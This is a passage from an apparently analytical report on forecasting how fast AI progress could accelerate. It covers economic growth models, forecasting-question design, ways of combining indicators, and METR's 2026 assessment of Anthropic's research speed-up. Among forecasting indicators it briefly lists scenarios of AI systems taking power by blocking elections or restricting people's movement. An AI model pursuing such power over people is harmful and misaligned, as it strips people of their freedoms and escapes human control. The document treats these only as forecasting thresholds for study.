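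Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models a feedback loop in which investment buys chips and pays for research, which together increase effective compute. More effective compute lets AI automate more tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested. The share of tasks that AI can do rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute. For example, if AI can do 10% of tasks at the start and needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all of them, each tenfold increase adds 22.5 percentage points.

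Several parts of the model slow the loop down. Expanding the stock of chips costs disproportionately more the faster it happens, and about 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Efficiency improves more slowly as it approaches a physical limit. Once it is halfway there on a logarithmic scale, it improves at half the speed it otherwise would.

*GATE* makes research depend on total spending and does not track how much of it AI does, so a forecaster can get output and the share of automated tasks from a simulation, but not a labour speed-up. In the model, a planner chooses all investment to maximise the long-run value of consumption, and by default has perfect foresight. Real investors who doubted that AI would pay off would probably spend less, which would delay automation and growth.

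The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* covers research in more detail but leaves out the wider economy, so it can't be used to apply Christiano's test. Its first stage extrapolates time horizons to the point where AI automates coding. AI then runs experiments faster, but computing power increasingly limits how many it can run. In the second stage, AI improves its research taste, meaning its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. Whether the third stage becomes an explosion depends mainly on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. If it does, AI progress can keep accelerating without more chips. Otherwise, progress may fizzle out until developers get more computing power.

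### Why economists expect slower growth

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, March 2026) traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to "weak links", which are hard-to-automate tasks that production can't do without. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes an example from the economist Charles Jones. An ordinary desktop now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

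Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share *s* of the economy, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)). Here *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another:

| *σ* | Infinite productivity in a third of the economy | Infinite productivity in 95% of the economy |
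|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 1.2 times the output | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 20 times |
| 0.61 (GATE's usual value) | 1.9 times | 108 times |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti roughly estimate that all cognitive work makes up a third of the economy. With their value of *σ*, doing all of it instantly and for free would raise output by less than a fifth. The gain would be larger if the people who used to do this work moved to the remaining tasks.

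In the full model, automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. In one version, AI continues the historical pattern of American business, and growth rises only from 2% to about 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

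The faster version has an exponent of about 2, higher than most estimates for AI research, but the explosion still takes decades. Much of the reason is that growth starts slowly. In the tenfold formula, an exponent of 2.06 gives about nine months if *A* initially triples each year, but 20 years if it initially grows by 4.2% a year, as income does at the start of this simulation. Weak links delay the explosion further. The simple equation would reach infinity after about 22 years, while the full simulation takes almost 40.

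Some of the inputs are shaky. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each decade, and they call this measurement "heroic". They use it to calculate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If tasks were automated only half as quickly as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points.

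Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it puts automation earlier than even the fastest scenario does. As of July 2026, that scenario had growth reaching 13% by 2040. The weak-link argument best explains what happens while important tasks still need people. It doesn't establish when AI will be able to do those tasks, so a forecaster who expects AI to do nearly everything within a few years could accept the argument and still predict explosive growth.

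Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also points out that the weak links that delay AI's benefits could bring its dangers sooner. Someone who misuses AI to break one essential link, such as the financial system, could do enormous damage long before AI has strengthened all the other links.

### Which assumptions matter for which measure

Changing one assumption at a time shows which measures depend on it:

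| Assumption | Measure it affects most directly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Growth exponent | Research pace | Pace reaches 10 after 4.1 years with an exponent of 1.2 and after 1.6 years with 1.5 |
| Extra compute needed for full automation | Milestone interval | With tenfold growth a year, a 10,000-fold gap takes four years and a 100-fold gap takes two |
| Shortest possible round of improvement | Highest research pace | Rounds that shrink from a year to a month allow a pace of 12, and to a week, 52 |
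| Substitution between tasks in the economy | Output growth | Infinite productivity in a third of the economy multiplies output by 1.2 or by 3.4 |

How easily tasks substitute for one another can matter a lot for one measure and hardly at all for another. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning this for research tasks would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty. In the wider economy, substitution between tasks largely determines how much output grows. More data on substitution could therefore settle part of the disagreement about growth while doing little to resolve disagreement about an intelligence explosion.

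A simulation covers only the uncertainty that the modeller puts into it. In the miniature model, an exponent of 1.5 without a bottleneck gives a short milestone interval, a tenfold research pace and explosive growth. These three results agree because they come from the same equation. If research actually needed a two-year experiment that nobody could shorten, all three would be wrong, and more runs of the model would not reveal the error.

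Errors of this kind can be large. Between April and December 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed back its median for full coding automation by about three to five years, mostly because it modelled research automation better rather than because of new evidence. Lifland had expected mistakes in the earlier model, so his own median was 2030 when the model's estimate was December 2028. For the same reason, he adjusted the new model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032.

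Such adjustments are guesses, but leaving them out means assuming that the model has no mistakes. A forecaster can also run models with different structures, such as one with weak links and one without, and report the gap between them separately from the range within each. If the exponent model gives explosive growth by 2030 and the weak-link model gives 3% growth, a single pooled range would hide that the difference comes from assumptions about how the economy works.

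## Combining forecasts and indicators without a single model

An analyst who doesn't trust any one model's simulations to provide every measure can break takeoff into smaller questions, forecast each one, and work out what the answers imply together. This doesn't require equations for research or the economy, but the analyst has to judge which questions matter, how much weight to give each answer, and which answers are based on the same evidence.

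### Question clusters and conditional trees

The psychologist Philip Tetlock is known for the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament launched by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Tournament questions have to be narrow enough to settle, but governments usually care about much broader ones. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) proposes question clusters, which are sets of small yes-or-no questions whose answers together approximate an answer to a broad one. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Tetlock wants suggestions for strong AI signposts*, passed on Tetlock's request for such questions about AI.

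A cluster of questions on takeoff might cover whether time horizons will double in under three months, whether an AI company will report a research pace of 2, and whether US output will grow by 6% in a year. Writing dozens of such questions is easier than choosing the few whose answers would change someone's mind.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe a method that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) developed for making this choice. Their main question was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, but the same steps would work for takeoff speed:

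1. An interviewer asks an expert for the probability of the main outcome.
2. The expert names events at successive dates that have at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change that probability.
3. Question writers turn each event into a precise question, and look for cases in which it would give a misleading yes or no.
4. Forecasters estimate how likely each event is, and what probability they would give the main outcome if it happened and if it didn't.
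5. The researchers rank the questions by value of information, which is how much the answer would change the main forecast on average.

As a simplified example of the last step, suppose a forecaster gives fast takeoff a 30% chance and thinks an indicator has a 32% chance of appearing. The forecast would rise to 56% if the indicator appeared and fall to 18% if it didn't, so learning whether it appeared would move the forecast by about 17 points on average. A more dramatic event might raise the forecast to 90% but have only a 1% chance of happening. Asking about that event would be much less useful, because the answer would move the forecast by little more than one point on average.

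FRI interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and wrote 75 questions. One of the highest-ranked questions is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do at least one of several things, such as preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months. Without these thresholds, people could argue indefinitely about whether AI had taken power from anyone.

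Eight superforecasters then compared some of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = .025). Among questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The nine-fold result is promising but weakly supported. It is based on eight people's estimates of how much they would change their minds, often made in a minute or less per question, and nobody can check whether they were right until the questions start to resolve in 2030. The platform questions were also a weak baseline, because they weren't written to be informative about extinction. Even the best question would have removed only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average, which is a good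 reason to use a cluster of indicators instead of looking for a single decisive one.

The ranking of questions also depends on who rates them. The superforecasters, relatively sceptical about the risk, learned most from questions about concrete harm. The experts, mostly worried about it, put more weight on advanced capabilities and on whether developers had made AI safe. An analyst who wants to settle a dispute should therefore get ratings from both sides. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened part of this exercise to the public. For each of four indicators, it asks users for the probability of extinction if the indicator occurs and if it doesn't.

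The interviews and question writing took a lot of work, and AI can now do some of it. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions and resolve them several months later. They estimate that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous. An unambiguous question can still be uninformative, so someone also has to rate how informative the questions are.

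### Writing a question that resolves

"Will time horizons grow much faster in 2027?" is a natural indicator of acceleration, but nobody could settle it. A usable version is "Will METR estimate a 50% time horizon of at least 1,000 hours for any AI model released in 2027?", together with these rules:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Threshold | METR's central estimate must be at least 1,000 hours. A confidence interval that reaches 1,000 is not enough. |
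| Source | METR's public time-horizon page at 12:00 UTC on 31 March 2028. |
| Revisions | Only the figure on the page at that time counts, even if METR published a different one earlier. |
| New tasks | If METR has replaced its task suite, its estimates from the newest suite count. |
| Retired or saturated benchmark | If METR no longer publishes these horizons, or says its tasks are too short to tell whether a model has passed 1,000 hours, three judges named in advance decide by majority from other published tests. |

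The right threshold depends on the question's purpose. If the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach about 500 hours by the end of 2027. A threshold of 1,000 hours is twice that, so a yes would be evidence of acceleration. A threshold of 300 hours would mostly test whether the existing trend continued.

The last rule is for cases like mid-2026, when the best models had become too capable for METR's tasks to measure, as Wiblin (2026) noted in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* A forecasting question about whether METR would report a 30-hour horizon by August could have resolved to no simply because METR had no way to measure one.

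Cancelling the question in such cases would disproportionately remove the futures with the fastest progress from the record, because tests are most likely to run out when models improve quickly. Judges' decisions are less precise than a published number, but they keep those futures in the record.

Each forecast also needs a date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. Anyone who answered after that had much better evidence than someone who answered in April.

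### When indicators repeat each other

The analyst combines the observed indicators using their likelihood ratios. An indicator's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely it is to appear if takeoff will be fast than if it won't. The analyst converts the starting probability of fast takeoff into odds, multiplies the odds by each ratio, and converts the result back into a probability.

Suppose the starting probability of fast takeoff is 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. Three indicators have appeared:

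| Indicator | Chance if takeoff will be fast | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capability index speeds up | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Time horizons speed up | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Economic growth stays normal | 63% | 90% | 0.7 |

If the three pieces of evidence are independent, the combined ratio is 3 × 2 × 0.7 = 4.2. The odds become 0.43 × 4.2 = 1.8, a probability of 64%. But if the index and the time horizons rest on the same benchmarks, the analyst should count them as one piece of evidence with a ratio of 3. The combined ratio is then 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, the odds become 0.9, and the probability is 47%.

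An indicator with a ratio of 2 can add nothing to what another indicator already shows. Suppose time horizons speed up in 90% of cases where the index does and in 15% of cases where it doesn't, whether or not takeoff will be fast. If takeoff will be fast, they speed up with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 60%. If not, the probability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 30%. Taken alone, the time horizons have a ratio of 2. But they are related to takeoff speed only through the index, so someone who has already seen the index learns nothing more about takeoff from them.

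Real indicators usually overlap only partly. The analyst can then ask how much more likely the time-horizon result would be under fast takeoff than without it, given that the index has already sped up. If it would be 1.3 times as likely, the combined ratio is 3 × 1.3 × 0.7 = 2.73 and the probability of fast takeoff is 54%.

An indicator that fails to appear is also evidence. If the index had not sped up, the ratio would have been 40% divided by 80%, or 0.5. Someone who updates only when an indicator appears will gradually become too confident in a fast takeoff.

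The ratios are guesses, since nobody has a record of past takeoffs to estimate them from, so other values are worth trying. Using a ratio of 2 for the index instead of 3 lowers the result from 47% to 37.5%.

### Why averaging across definitions misleads

Suppose one forecaster gives these probabilities for three definitions of fast takeoff, all with a deadline of the end of 2031:

| Definition | Probability |
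|---|---|
| Research pace reaches 2 for a full year | 70% |
| Superintelligence arrives within a year of automated AI research | 40% |
| World output grows by at least 30% in a year | 15% |

The average, 42%, is the share of the three definitions that the forecaster expects to be met. It isn't the probability of any event the forecaster considered. The chance that at least one definition is met must be at least 70%, and the chance that all three are met can't exceed 15%. The average also depends on which definitions are on the list. Adding an easy one with a 90% probability would raise it to 54%, even if the forecaster's beliefs about AI stayed the same.

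This can lead to bad decisions. A retraining programme might cost $2 billion and save $10 billion if output grew by 30% in a year, but nothing otherwise. The relevant probability is 15%, so the expected saving is $1.5 billion, less than the programme costs. Using 42% instead would raise the expected saving to $4.2 billion and make the programme seem well worth funding.

If three forecasters had given 70%, 40% and 15% for the same definition, their average would be a reasonable summary, although it would hide how much they disagreed.

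A weighted index of different definitions can still be useful for tracking change, provided the questions and weights stay fixed. If the average rises from 42% to 50% in six months, the forecaster's expectations have moved towards faster takeoff. The analyst then has to look at the components, because a rise in the research forecast from 70% to 95% would affect the index as much as a rise in the growth forecast from 15% to 40%, but would have very different implications for the retraining programme.

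### A 69-year gap from a change of wording

Respondents may not treat two descriptions of nearly the same event as equivalent. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked some researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labor", which requires the same for every occupation. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible and ignore adoption. The median was 2047 for the first question and 2116 for the second.

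Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people should also be able to do every job. But the forecast dates for these two milestones were more than 60 years apart in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. One difference between the questions is that respondents considered several particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last that machines could do, before giving a date for all jobs. Another is that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

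The forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. Some respondents gave the year by which machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of arriving, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, which put the 50% date 34 years away.

The same survey asked about an intelligence explosion in three ways, each starting from the arrival of high-level machine intelligence:

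| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Is it broadly correct that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years? | About an even chance |
| Will global technological progress be dramatically faster within two years? | 20% |
| Will AI be vastly better than people at all professions within two years? | 10% |

Someone could cite this one survey for a 50%, 20% or 10% chance of fast takeoff, depending on which question they chose. The questions differ in substance, so unlike the gap between tasks and jobs, the spread doesn't show that anyone was inconsistent.

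Grace and colleagues reported the dates for tasks and jobs separately. Adamczewski later combined them in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). He fitted a probability curve to each respondent's answers, resampled the answers about jobs so that both questions had equal weight, and took the median across the curves. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

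His case for combining them is partly practical. He found seven papers that cited either result, and six of them mentioned only the earlier date, the one for tasks, so separate results let readers pick whichever they prefer. He also points out that the original analysis already merged the two ways of asking for dates. But 2073 is far from the result of either question, and it represents a typical view only if the two questions describe the same event. That is plausible for tasks and jobs but clearly false for research pace and world output, so his argument doesn't justify averaging different definitions of takeoff.

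A more recent survey shows how two similar dates can mean different things. FRI's April–May 2026 panel defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert's date was 2050. The median superforecaster's was 2047, the same as the 2023 date for tasks, but the new definition leaves out physical work. The dates also assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying that by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 gives about a 40% chance by that year.

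A summary can misstate a correct answer. *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the same panel, first put the average expert's probability of rapid AI progress by 2030 at 23%. In the corrected wording, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that progress was rapid. An expert who is sure that exactly 23% will say so gives zero probability to a majority saying so.

### How dashboards and composite indices set their weights

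Metaculus lists its AI questions side by side. In July 2026, its users' median date was September 2027 for "weakly general AI" and November 2030 for "general AI". Keeping these forecasts separate lets readers see that much of the difference between two headlines about AGI may come from which question each one used.

Epoch AI once went further and merged five forecasts with different definitions of advanced AI. Three came from the 2022 AI Impacts survey, Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety, and the others from Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy:

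| Forecast | Probability by 2050 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 40% | 0.08 |
| Metaculus | 63% | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety | 60% | 0.40 |
| Cotra | 60% | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | 44% | 0.12 |
| Composite | 57% | 1.00 |

Samotsvety's forecast counted five times as much as a survey of hundreds of researchers. With equal weights, the composite would have been 53%. The weights had little effect here because the forecasts were fairly close, but they would matter a lot for forecasts like 70%, 40% and 15%.

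The composite is a weighted geometric average of odds. To calculate it, one converts each probability into odds, raises each to the power of its weight, multiplies the results and converts the product back into a probability. This method gives extreme forecasts more influence than an ordinary average. Adamczewski gives the example of one person who says 10% and another who says 1%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric average of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This sensitivity is an advantage if the extreme forecaster has good reasons and a drawback if that person is overconfident. A single forecast of exactly zero would also reduce the composite to zero.

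Metaculus also publishes indices, which combine questions about a broad topic into a score from −100 to 100. The score is a weighted average of the questions. According to Metaculus's announcement, an index's creators decide whether a yes to each question raises or lowers the score. They also set each question's weight, either by judgement or with a calculation such as value of information.

Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* came out of a workshop at The Curve, a conference held in November 2024. Participants imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030 and chose three questions to ask an oracle about the world just before then. They discussed the suggestions, narrowed them to eight, and each distributed ten points among those eight. Metaculus publishes the index's weights and invites users to dispute them. It says its newer AI Diffusion Index uses 21 questions to track how quickly society adopts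 AI through 2030.

The choice of weights can change the sign of such an index. If a forecast of 100% scores 100 and a forecast of 0% scores −100, forecasts of 70%, 40% and 15% score 40, −20 and −70. With equal weights, the index is −17. If the 70% question gets three times the weight of each of the others, the index is +6. The first result suggests that fast takeoff is unlikely and the second that it is slightly more likely than not, although the forecasts are the same. The ECI avoids this choice because its statistical model sets the weights.

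### Checking that forecasts fit together

A milestone can't be likelier by a given date than another milestone it requires. Suppose a forecaster defines superintelligence so that it includes the ability to do all AI research, and gives these probabilities:

| | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do all coding for AI research | 30% | 50% | 75% |
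| AI can do all AI research | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| Superintelligence | 10% | 50% | 65% |

The forecasts for 2028 and 2035 pass the check, but those for 2030 don't. Superintelligence can't have a 50% chance if AI that can do all AI research has only a 45% chance. The forecaster has to raise the 45% or lower the 50%, and the check doesn't show which.

The check applies only if one milestone requires the other. World output could grow by 30% in a year without superintelligence, so those two milestones have no fixed order.

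Conditional forecasts provide another test of consistency. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving by 2032 and, if it does, a 60% chance of explosive growth (30% output growth) by the same year. The chance of both is 24%, so their forecast for explosive growth by 2032 must be at least 24%. A separate forecast of 15% would contradict this.

The researchers' answers about tasks and jobs failed the check as a group, since they predicted that every task would be automated decades before every job. The two questions went to different random groups, so this doesn't prove that any individual was inconsistent. The test is stricter when the same people answer both questions, because if every person's forecasts are in the right order, the group medians must be too.

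Surveys can include coherence checks and let participants update their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) did both in its survey of 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public.

Passing every check doesn't make a forecast accurate. Someone who gives every milestone a 1% chance by 2100 is perfectly coherent.

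### A format for reporting

A useful report keeps the forecasts separate, shows how they depend on one another and gives one summary for one decision. For the three definitions above, it could start with this table:

| Event by the end of 2031 | Probability | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Research pace reaches 2 for a full year | 70% | Uses some of the same company data as the next forecast |
| Superintelligence arrives within a year of automated AI research | 40% | 55% if research pace reaches 2, and 5% if it doesn't |
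| World output grows by at least 30% in a year | 15% | 30% if superintelligence arrives that quickly, and 5% if it doesn't |

The last column also lets readers check the numbers. For example, 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 5% = 40%, and 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%. If new evidence raised the research forecast from 70% to 90% and the conditional forecasts stayed the same, the other two would rise to 50% and 17.5%.

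The decision determines which row matters most. Sarma and colleagues argue that officials have made too little use of forecasts partly because a bare probability doesn't tell them what their own choices would change. A summary should therefore include the effect of acting. Suppose a government is considering a $30 million emergency team that would prevent $150 million of damage if superintelligence followed automated research within a year, and none otherwise. The team is worth its cost if that event has more than a 20% chance:

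The decision is whether to fund the emergency team in June 2027. The forecast is a 40% chance of superintelligence within a year of automated AI research by the end of 2031. The team is worth funding if that chance is above 20%, so the recommendation is to fund it, and the probability would have to halve to change this. The decision should be reviewed in six months, or as soon as AI completes a software project of several weeks on its own.

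Sarma and colleagues suggest the trigger for an early review. They also propose revisiting plans if AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. If the forecasts behind the 40% ranged from 10% to 60%, the summary should give that range too, because some of the forecasters would then advise against funding the team.

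## A worked case: the conflicting evidence of late 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a pace of 1.97.

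On 5 November, METR published its own assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Over the next few weeks, critics and forecasters compared it with other indexes, task horizons and staff surveys, and reached very different conclusions.

### What METR saw

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny, they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes a longer list from METR, which also includes Anthropic's forecasts for a future model and its analyses of how much AI was speeding up the company.

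Some of the scores came from models that Anthropic had not released. METR knew when each became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could put them on the same timeline as public models. It did not ask to try the unreleased models.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could turn down requests and redact anything non-public. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, since a description of what makes research faster would help a competitor, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the main conclusion.

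They therefore have to consider how independent METR is. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited the group in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

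### From an index to a judgement

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Estimate | Research pace | Source of the uncertainty or difference |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Noise in the scores |
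| AECI, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | Method |
| AECI, all developers' models | 1.4 | Set of models |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising | All the evidence, including what Anthropic redacted |

A pace of 1.1 would be barely any acceleration, so the index alone doesn't establish a doubling. METR's final range starts at 1.3, which suggests the redacted evidence made METR more confident that the speed-up was real. Mowshowitz similarly thinks the index is only the part of the case METR was allowed to publish.

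Adding models changed the result even within Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, the estimated pace rose from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to 1.9 when newer internal models were included.

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. If Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, its models have improved less than the index shows, and 1.9 is an overestimate. If other developers tune their models more heavily to benchmarks, their scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress, and 1.9 may be about right.

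METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. It thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. At a pace of 2, Anthropic makes one extra year of progress per year. If AI accounts for 0.8 of that extra year, the pace without AI would be 1.2.

By the same calculation, AI would add about a quarter of a year of progress per year at a pace of 1.3 and 1.6 years at a pace of 3. Both figures also depend on the 80%, which METR called substantially uncertain.

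METR's reasons for the 80% are redacted. The published interviews show some disagreement. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) notes that two of the 11 researchers METR quotes point to staff growth, which one ranked as the top cause and the other put in the top two. Another researcher favored a factor that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it wasn't AI.

The assessment also covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. METR did not publish separate figures for the stages of model training, so outsiders can't tell which stages AI helps most. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Its estimate therefore applies to people doing research with AI, not to AI improving itself without them.

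Lorica (2026) emphasises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters more for takeoff than the current pace does, but it is harder to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### A late version of OpenAI's jump

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread, nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's report with a different explanation. The best ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but only OpenAI's models show this break clearly. Anthropic's models show no speed-up in 2024, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, which is also visible in the ordinary ECI. Perhaps Anthropic got the gains from large-scale reasoning training about a year later than OpenAI.

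On this view the leading models did not double their pace twice. Here is an example with invented numbers, in index points gained per year:

| | March to August 2024 | September 2024 to October 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Trend in the best score | 8 | 16 | 18 |

Anthropic's pace doubles, from 9 to 18 points a year. The best score rose by about 13.5 points a year on average over the same baseline period, because OpenAI was already improving faster for most of that time. The best score's pace is therefore only about 1.3 times its baseline. These ratios are close to METR's 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers, although nobody in the example has used AI to speed up research.

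METR agrees that factors other than AI influenced the speed-up in late 2025. The dispute is about what has kept the pace high since then. Cotra argues that a faster pace needs ever more research labour, because discoveries get harder to find. But in nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI's models held their faster pace after 2024, when AI agents were still too weak to help much. If so, a new training method can apparently sustain a higher pace for at least a while without AI doing the extra work.

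If Anthropic is repeating OpenAI's jump, its scores should keep rising at about the present rate, whereas if AI is speeding up its own development, the rate should keep increasing. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, so a second break in OpenAI's scores would be evidence that agents speed up research. The absence of one would support nostalgebraist's view.

### A jump from a larger model

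Alternatively, Mythos Preview's scores may have jumped once because Anthropic made the model unusually large. Mythos is a model family above Opus, Anthropic's earlier top family. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that the new models were larger, and suggests that Anthropic may have used more computing power than its earlier trend would predict. If so, later progress might return to a slower pace. The article also suggests that Anthropic may have optimised its models for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the scores.

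A one-off jump can look like a faster trend for a year or so. Suppose the index normally rises by 15 points a year and a larger model adds 10 points once. The index gains 25 points that year, so it appears to be rising about 1.7 times as fast as usual, but it gains only 15 points the next year.

Scores from after the jump can distinguish the two. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's newer internal models rule out a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. But a jump combined with a smaller acceleration is still possible. dprkay had Claude draw seven modified versions of METR's graph. In one, a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate fitted the scores quite well. Another started the faster trend ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to benefit from the model, and put progress at 1.69 times the earlier rate.

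dprkay suspects that the pace was around 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. This would make METR's figure a little too high as an average for the year but about right for the autumn. It would also be more important for takeoff than a single doubling, because it would mean that progress was still accelerating. But seven graphs of the same few models are not seven pieces of evidence, and dprkay also considers it possible that the pattern is only noise.

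METR's finding that training compute didn't grow faster seems hard to reconcile with a jump from a larger model. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have used as much compute as the usual trend predicts, while the Opus models released around the same time used much less. Comparing Mythos with Opus would then make it look like a bigger departure from the trend than it was.

Opus models have also improved quickly since then, at almost 35 points a year on one of dprkay's graphs, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos. They can't sustain this rate for long without overtaking the larger Mythos models. Part of their progress may be a catch-up effect from training on the output of Mythos. A forecaster who extrapolated the Opus line alone would probably overestimate future progress.

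### Task horizons inside OpenAI and Google

These explanations concern why scores on well-specified tasks have risen faster, while Naam objects that such scores are weak evidence about real research work. METR's 50% time horizon has reached about a working week, and Kinniment and colleagues estimate that it doubles every 3.6 months. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents at OpenAI finish 46% of the research tasks staff give them that would take a person two to four hours.

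In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with the growth in code and experiments. A follow-up on 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), tracks inputs to OpenAI's research, such as agent use and researchers' time, and outputs such as code, experiments and OpenAI's own version of the ECI.

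The "research intern" and the 46% are compatible, because an agent can complete some tasks that last several days while failing at half of those that last three hours. People also still help the agents. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the tasks OpenAI's agents successfully completed in four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The four to eight hours are the time the agents took, not the time a person would have needed, so they can't be compared directly with a time horizon.

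Naam compares horizons at an 80% success rate, using figures that OpenAI and Google published for their internal work. He converts ECI scores into METR-style horizons and divides them by the internal ones:

| Benchmark-based horizon | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's |
|---|---|---|
| The companies' own models | 33 times as long | 41 times |
| Best model in the world on 1 September | 133 times | 177 times |
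| The *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |

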